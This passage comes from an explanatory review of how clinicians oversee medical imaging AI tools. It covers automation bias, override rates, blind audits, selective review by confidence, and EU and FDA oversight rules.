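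In a Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they found 81% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women. In the original screening, other radiologists had found 61% and wrongly recalled 2%. Both rates were higher in the test, as would happen if readers there needed less evidence to raise an alarm. However, the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers.

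Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Their main finding was also that when targets are rare, people become readier to answer "absent", but do not reliably get better or worse at telling targets from other things. The shift was larger when people learned the right answer after every image, which constantly reminded them how rare targets were. Professionals seldom get such feedback, so laboratory experiments that provide it may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias.

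These experiments concern rare diseases and objects, not rare mistakes by a tool, but research on automation suggests a similar pattern. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one experiment detected more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable. Alertness may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of the 24 defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

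Frequent errors don't guarantee detection either. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students an AI that classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants it was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. Only six participants reported noticing the decline without being asked about it directly. In the last block, the 48 participants gave the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help.

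### Which way experiments mislead

Most experiments with professionals contain far more errors than ordinary work. In the pill experiment by Lester and colleagues, the software's error rate was 21%, compared with its usual 1.5%. In the mammography experiment, the tool's error rate was 30%. At the pill software's usual rate, a pharmacist would have to check well over 1,000 bottles to see 20 errors.

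Experiments with planted errors probably overstate the share of errors that professionals catch, but they also greatly overstate how many errors get through. Suppose 21% of a tool's results are wrong in an experiment and people miss 20% of those errors, which leaves 42 missed errors per 1,000 cases. If only 1.5% of results are wrong in ordinary use and people miss 40% of the errors, six per 1,000 get through. A more reliable tool can therefore make its users less watchful and still let fewer errors through.

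Hazard tests have the same weakness. A quarter of the plans in the margin test and half of those in the checklist test contained errors, so the 88% detection rate with a checklist is probably a best case. The failures are more likely to carry over to practice, because physicists who don't check margins in a test full of errors are unlikely to start when errors are rare. But they may have raised so many false alarms partly because being tested made them suspicious.

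A department can get a more realistic estimate of its detection rate by planting errors in its own routine work at a low rate. Evans and colleagues did this with cancers and suggest the method as a form of audit. With one wrong measurement in every 100 scans, 5,000 scans would supply 50 planted errors, enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points. Planting errors is better supported as a way to measure vigilance than as a way to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Staff would have to keep every planted measurement out of the patient's record, including those that the reviewer accepted.

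## Tools in use: surveys, records and selective review

Researchers can learn how professionals review results outside of experiments by asking them or by looking at the software's records of their decisions.

### BoneXpert and its users

The Danish company Visiana launched BoneXpert in 2009 to replace human bone-age reading completely. The program finds the bones in a hand X-ray, estimates an age for each one and averages the results. It drops any bone that looks too different from its training examples, or whose estimated age is too far from the average (more than 2.4 years in children over seven). If fewer than eight bones remain, it gives no result. By April 2021, about 200 departments were using it for more than 100,000 analyses a year.

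Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, surveyed 282 radiologists who used the program, and 97 replied. The share who spent more than two minutes assessing each bone age fell from 86% before their departments bought the program to 21% afterwards.

Of the respondents, 33% said they let BoneXpert take over the rating completely, but only about 18% no longer looked at the image. The figures differ because a radiologist can leave the rating to the software and still look at the X-ray for other reasons. Sixty percent wanted to check for abnormalities, such as disorders of bone growth, which the program does not diagnose. Only 14% looked to check the bone age, and 13% believed that the law required a radiologist to see every image.

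| How often respondents override BoneXpert's value | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 40% |
| In less than 5% of cases | 43% |
| In 5–25% of cases | 5% |
| In more than 25% of cases | 4% |
| Don't know or can't answer | 8% |

These rates are lower than they would be if radiologists read every X-ray independently and kept their own values. The typical gap between BoneXpert and a single human rater is 0.63 years. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a radiologist working independently would differ from the program by more than a year on about one in nine X-rays. Most respondents therefore either made no reading of their own or accepted the program's value despite a large gap.

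Accepting BoneXpert's result may well be sensible. It typically differs from a single rater's by 0.63 years but from the average of six raters by 0.45 years, so part of the larger gap comes from the single rater's own error. But the survey can't show whether the radiologists who never override BoneXpert are right to trust it or have stopped checking.

Radiologists in smaller departments were more likely to leave the rating to the program (41%, compared with 25% in larger ones). The published p-value of 0.048 fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.10, so chance could explain the difference. The survey also favours the product, because two of its four authors work for Visiana, it went only to active users, and two thirds of them did not reply. It is therefore unsurprising that 99% of respondents would recommend the program.

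### What doctors say about a chest X-ray tool

Interviews can explain choices that a multiple-choice survey only counts. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore. Since January 2025, the clinic has used Lunit INSIGHT CXR software to label chest X-rays normal or abnormal. Doctors can act on a "normal" film immediately, while an "abnormal" one usually goes to a radiologist for a same-day report. A radiologist still reads every film by the next day, and the clinic can recall a patient if the software and the doctor missed something.

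The doctors complained that the software marked too many films as abnormal, and some preferred to wait for the radiologist in those cases. The clinic's records support this. Over ten weeks in 2025, the software marked 410 of 587 films (70%) as abnormal. In an earlier validation, it had detected 93.2% of abnormal films and cleared 71.7% of normal ones. At those rates, it would mark 70% of films as abnormal only if about 64% were abnormal. If 20% were abnormal, it would mark about 41%. Kuang and colleagues note that many chest X-rays in primary care show nothing clinically important, so the software probably clears a smaller share of normal films in daily use than it did in the validation.

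Doctors trusted the software more when it agreed with their own reading or the radiologist's. Agreement with the radiologist is useful evidence, but agreement with the doctor is weaker evidence, because the doctor and the software may both miss the same faint shadow. Doctors who were confident at reading X-rays found the software most useful, since they were willing to act before the radiologist reported. Less confident doctors, who most needed help, tended to wait for the report, so the software made the least difference to them.

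The radiologist's continued involvement made the programme acceptable to the doctors. One objected that without a radiologist, "100 percent of the responsibility" would fall on the family doctor. Others believed the software helped radiologists report faster, but the study did not measure reporting times. Some doctors may have softened their criticism because the interviewer was a physician, the interviews took place at the clinic, and a colleague who ran the programme attended the first two sessions.

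### Nurses who preferred narrower ranges

Clear ratings of a display can still be misleading. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses about a system that uses motion sensors in older people's homes to predict urinary infections. The nurses saw a single probability, an uncalibrated range and a range described as calibrated, and rated how clear and trustworthy each display was and whether it could influence their decisions. Ratings were mixed for the single probability, mostly negative for the uncalibrated range and mostly positive for the calibrated range.

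Ugwu and colleagues take this as support for calibrated ranges, but those ranges were also narrower, averaging 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for the uncalibrated ones. A nurse can see how wide a range is on a graph but not whether it is calibrated. One nurse wrote that a smaller range would make the graph more useful for diagnosis.

The "calibrated" ranges may not have been calibrated either. The method assigns 0.75 to infection and 0.25 to no infection, and places each range around the value for the predicted answer. The range should contain the value for the true answer at least 90% of the time. But a range 0.20 wide around the wrong value can't include the right one, so coverage can't be much higher than the share of correct predictions, which was about 70%. If the ranges were miscalibrated in this way, the nurses preferred an overconfident display. They made no decisions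 about patients, so the survey can't show whether the display would have misled them.

### What self-report leaves out

Research on clinical AI relies heavily on self-report. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so mainly through self-report. Surveys and interviews are good for finding out why people avoid a tool, what they fear and which duties they think they have. They can't measure over-reliance, because a radiologist who unknowingly accepts a wrong bone age can't report the error.

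### What an override rate means

Routine records do not rely on memory. If the software stores both its own value and the approved one, the share of results that people change is easy to calculate. As with edit logs, however, a low share may reflect either a good tool or inattentive review.

Blind re-measurement can separate these explanations. A department draws a random sample of accepted results and asks a qualified person to measure the original images again without seeing the tool's value or the approved one, since either could anchor the new measurement. The sample has to be random because reviewers who chose cases they found suspicious would find the errors they already notice.

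Suppose two departments each process 10,000 scans a year and change 2% of the results. Each then re-measures all the changed results and 200 of the accepted ones.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Results changed | 200 | 200 |
| Changes that corrected a serious error | 150 | 150 |
| Serious errors among 200 accepted results | 1 | 16 |
| Estimated serious errors left in the records | 49 | 784 |
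| Share of serious errors that reviewers caught | 75% | 16% |

Departments A and B have identical override rates, but A has a good tool and fairly careful reviewers, while B's reviewers miss most of the errors. The true error rate among accepted results could be as high as 2.8% in department A and is probably between 5% and 13% in department B, so a sample of 200 is large enough to tell them apart. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% rate would take a much larger sample.

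The person who re-measures can also be wrong. If the reader's and the tool's errors in ejection fraction are independent, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 points, their values will differ by more than 15 points on nearly 4% of scans. A second blinded reader should therefore measure the scans with large differences before anyone attributes those differences to the tool. With 200 scans, the average difference would also show, to within about one point, how much higher or lower the tool reads than the department's own staff.

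High override rates are just as ambiguous, because reviewers may be correcting a poor tool's errors or making a good tool's results worse, as some radiologists did in the American bone-age trial. Re-measuring the changed results shows which is happening.

Few published records appear to combine override rates with this kind of check. *Beyond chronological age* compared a commercial bone-age tool with paediatric radiologists by type of case, and found the closest agreement in orthopaedic patients. A department could use such a breakdown to decide which patients to sample more heavily, but agreement alone doesn't show whether radiologists corrected the tool's errors. The Singapore clinic published counts of how the software sorted the films, but not of how often doctors overruled it. Departments whose software keeps the original value can already work out their override rates, and the check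 would take a few hours of blind measurement.

### Selective review, step by step

If the blind check finds few errors, a department may decide that reviewing every result is a poor use of time. By the cost rule for review, it should then send a person only the results that are likely enough to be wrong. This is selective review, and it has five steps:

1. Run the tool on local cases with reference values, and choose a confidence threshold above which serious errors are acceptably rare.
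2. Test that threshold on new cases. If 300 results above it contain no serious error, the true rate is probably below 1%.
3. Release results above the threshold without review.
4. Send the rest to a person, who should preferably measure the scan before seeing the tool's value.
5. Re-measure a random sample of the released results blind, and stop releasing them if too many are wrong.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 scans fall below the confidence threshold, and 11% of those have serious errors, compared with 1% of the other 8,000. If a person reviews only the scans below the threshold, they see 220 of the 300 scans with serious errors, and the other 80 go into patients' records unchecked.

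The audit in step 5 can detect a rise in the error rate, though it can't find all 80 errors. Among 300 released results, the department should expect about three errors. If it stops releasing results when it finds eight or more, it will stop needlessly in only about 1% of audits. If a new scanner raises the error rate to 4%, the audit will detect the problem about nine times in ten. Checking 300 scans at two minutes each takes ten hours.

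BoneXpert has a simple form of built-in selection: it rejects unsuitable images. Thodberg and colleagues put the share at about 3% in their own clinical practice. Part of its check compares the bones with one another, which works well for an error in one bone but not for one that affects them all. The Singapore programme is more cautious, since a radiologist later reads every film the software classifies as normal. This can save the patient time but doesn't reduce the number of films radiologists read.

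### Ten per cent of the heart images

In *Temporal Uncertainty Localization to Enable Human-in-the-loop Analysis*, Yalcinkaya, Youssef and colleagues (2023) tested how well uncertainty can select heart-MRI results for review. They studied scans that follow a dye through the heart muscle. Each scan has around 300 frames, and analysing the blood flow requires an outline of the muscle in each one.

Their network processed overlapping patches of the image, so each pixel received several scores. A frame's uncertainty rating rose with the disagreement among these scores, relative to the size of the outlined area. The researchers trained the network on scans of 120 people from two medical centres and tested it on 20 people from a third. An expert then corrected either the most uncertain 10% of frames or a random 10%.

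| | No correction | Random 10% | Most uncertain 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed outlines, all frames | 16.2% | 14.4% | 11.3% |
| Overlap with reference (Dice), all frames | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Selected frames that the expert changed | – | 40.3% | 87.1% |

Correcting random frames hardly helped, because a random tenth of the frames contains only about a tenth of the failures. Correcting the uncertain frames was a much better use of the expert's time, because 46.8% of them had failed outlines, compared with 17.5% of the random ones.

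Even so, about 70% of the original failures remained after the expert had corrected the uncertain frames. If the expert fixed every failure in those frames, about one in eight of the outlines that nobody reviewed had failed. Reviewing more frames would find some of these failures, but the expert would see the most confident errors last. If every patch gives the same wrong answer, the scores agree and the frame appears reliable. Auditing a sample of released results can help estimate how common such errors are, but it corrects only the errors in that sample.

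A simple program could detect many of the failures in this experiment without a confidence score, because the researchers counted an outline as failed if it showed the heart muscle in disconnected pieces. A department could flag every such outline automatically and use uncertainty to look for errors that are harder to define, such as a smooth outline around the wrong tissue.

### Should people and software have separate roles?

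Selective review leaves some cases to the software alone. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argued more broadly for dividing the work between AI and humans in a 2025 editorial. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Rajpurkar argues that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". As a result, they sometimes ignore good output or follow bad output.

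The editorial proposes three arrangements. In the first, AI prepares material, such as a summary of the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan and AI drafts the report. The third sorts cases by complexity and clarity. AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment supports the third arrangement, since they calculated that most cases would be better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone. The first two arrangements separate the radiologist's work from the AI's less than they seem to. A radiologist who starts from an AI summary may overlook what the summary left out, and one who signs an AI-drafted report still has to check it. The editorial offers an argument rather than trial results, and it calls for pilot programmes that measure accuracy,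 efficiency and patient outcomes.

Liability is a serious obstacle to letting software clear scans alone. If it misses a disease, responsibility could fall on the manufacturer, the hospital or the doctor who ordered the scan. The Singapore doctors did not want to be held responsible. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest a clinical certification system for AI, perhaps run by independent bodies, because assessing how a tool works in practice goes beyond the FDA's usual scope. Certification could establish that a tool is good enough to work alone, but it would not settle who is legally liable when the tool fails.

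Another objection is that radiologists could lose skills they no longer practise. The median respondent to the BoneXpert survey reported 300 analyses a year. If the program rejected 3% of them and the radiologist read only those, that would leave nine bone ages a year, all from unusual or badly positioned hands. Rajpurkar and Topol partly address this by suggesting that a hospital could have the doctor go before the AI when teaching trainees. Experienced radiologists would need regular practice too, and the blind measurements in an audit would provide some.

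Automatic release can also remove a check that nobody had planned. Most BoneXpert users still look at the X-ray for signs of disease, so a department that released bone ages automatically would need someone to keep doing this.

### What European and US regulators ask

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. The article does not specifically require a confidence score or an error range, or set a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

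These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product-safety laws. The second date would normally apply to high-risk medical devices. In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to the amendments that set these dates, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The start was postponed partly because technical standards were delayed. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

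It is also unclear how to test compliance with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a manufacturer can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a cardiologist must review in an hour. Planted errors and blind re-measurement would give a regulator more concrete evidence than a statement that staff are aware of the problem.

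In the United States, FDA says more about uncertainty in *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), its final guidance for imaging devices that produce measurements. The guidance recommends what manufacturers should tell the agency and users. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Technical Performance Assessments of Quantitative Imaging*, manufacturers should set performance specifications that match the claims and uncertainty described in the labelling. A summary by DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, adds that they should help users understand when an automated device might produce a wrong output that is hard to spot, which is close to a warning about confident errors. But a general statement of uncertainty in the labelling does not give an error range for each patient, and the summary of the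 Clarius heart tool that FDA cleared in March 2026 describes no confidence figure.

FDA's newer *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers AI-enabled devices in general and includes recommendations on user interfaces, labelling, validation and monitoring after release. It is still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, so manufacturers could meet the legal requirements in other ways. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August to gather comments, but it sets no requirements.
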